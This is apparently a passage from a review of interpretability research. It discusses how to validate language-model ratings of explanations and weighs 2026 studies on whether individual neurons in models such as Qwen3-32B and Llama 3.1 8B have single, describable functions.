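In Bibal and Frénay's terms, this is a new heuristic, because a program produces the ratings. It is a better proxy for people's judgement than counting nodes, because a language model can notice when "petal length" is replaced by "attribute 3", but it is still a proxy. However, Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people or other AIs. If a program will read the explanations and act on them, testing them on that program is a user-based measure, though it wouldn't show that a doctor could follow them.

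To validate the simulated ratings, Corrales and colleagues would need real engineers, medical experts and non-technical users to rate the same explanations. The simulated and human ratings would have to agree on each explanation, ideally about as closely as people in the same group agree with one another. A language model that rated every explanation about 3.9 could match the human average without distinguishing good explanations from bad ones. Swapping explanations between patients, as Chen did with descriptions, would show whether the language model's ratings depend on the content of the explanations.

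Even perfect agreement would only make the language model a good predictor of satisfaction. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of meals, people preferred the explanations that were less helpful for catching mistakes, and an accurate simulation of them would have done the same. A simulated measure of understanding therefore needs to be checked against what people can do with an explanation. Developers would also have to repeat the check after using the score to choose explanations, because the chosen explanations might score well with the language model but not with people.

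### Are single neurons understandable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles", and estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

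The figures from 2023 were very different. Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a study by Anthropic, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Both may well have helped, but the two percentages also measure different things. A neuron counted toward the 1.7% only if a description of it did well on a test, while the 90% depends on judging which responses belong to the same job.

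Cammarata acknowledges how much this judgement matters. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it seems to have more jobs if weak activations count. Another detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who watched it develop could see a single job growing, but someone shown only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably see two. Cammarata treats the 90% as a broad indication and doubts that a single score matters much.

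Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to produce "John". Judged by its inputs alone, it would seem a typical example of a neuron with unrelated functions, and an automatic description of those inputs didn't mention the name.

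Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles rather than cases. Shone and Dunlap also count "John" as one concept, although a reader trying to work out the model's topic would still have to distinguish the evangelist from the software.

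*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. If a neuron responded only to Colorado, even the vague description "American places" would usually be enough, whereas the similar texts used in *SAEExplainer* would show that it is too broad.

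Their other test is more informative because it weights each error in a description by its effect on the model's predictions. They switched a neuron off, which made the predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. But language models also simulated the activations in this test, so it doesn't show that a person could use the descriptions equally well.

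Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token, in the parts of the network they tested, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If few neurons matter at a time, people have fewer to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse as SAE features.

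*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 language models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model is cleaner by share, but a person would have to read about twenty times as many neurons. The same group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

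The results also depend on which texts are used. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate bad behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

Another way to judge neurons is by whether people can use them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons according to what activated them and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they generally did better than a keyword search, so the information about each neuron was good enough to find useful ones.
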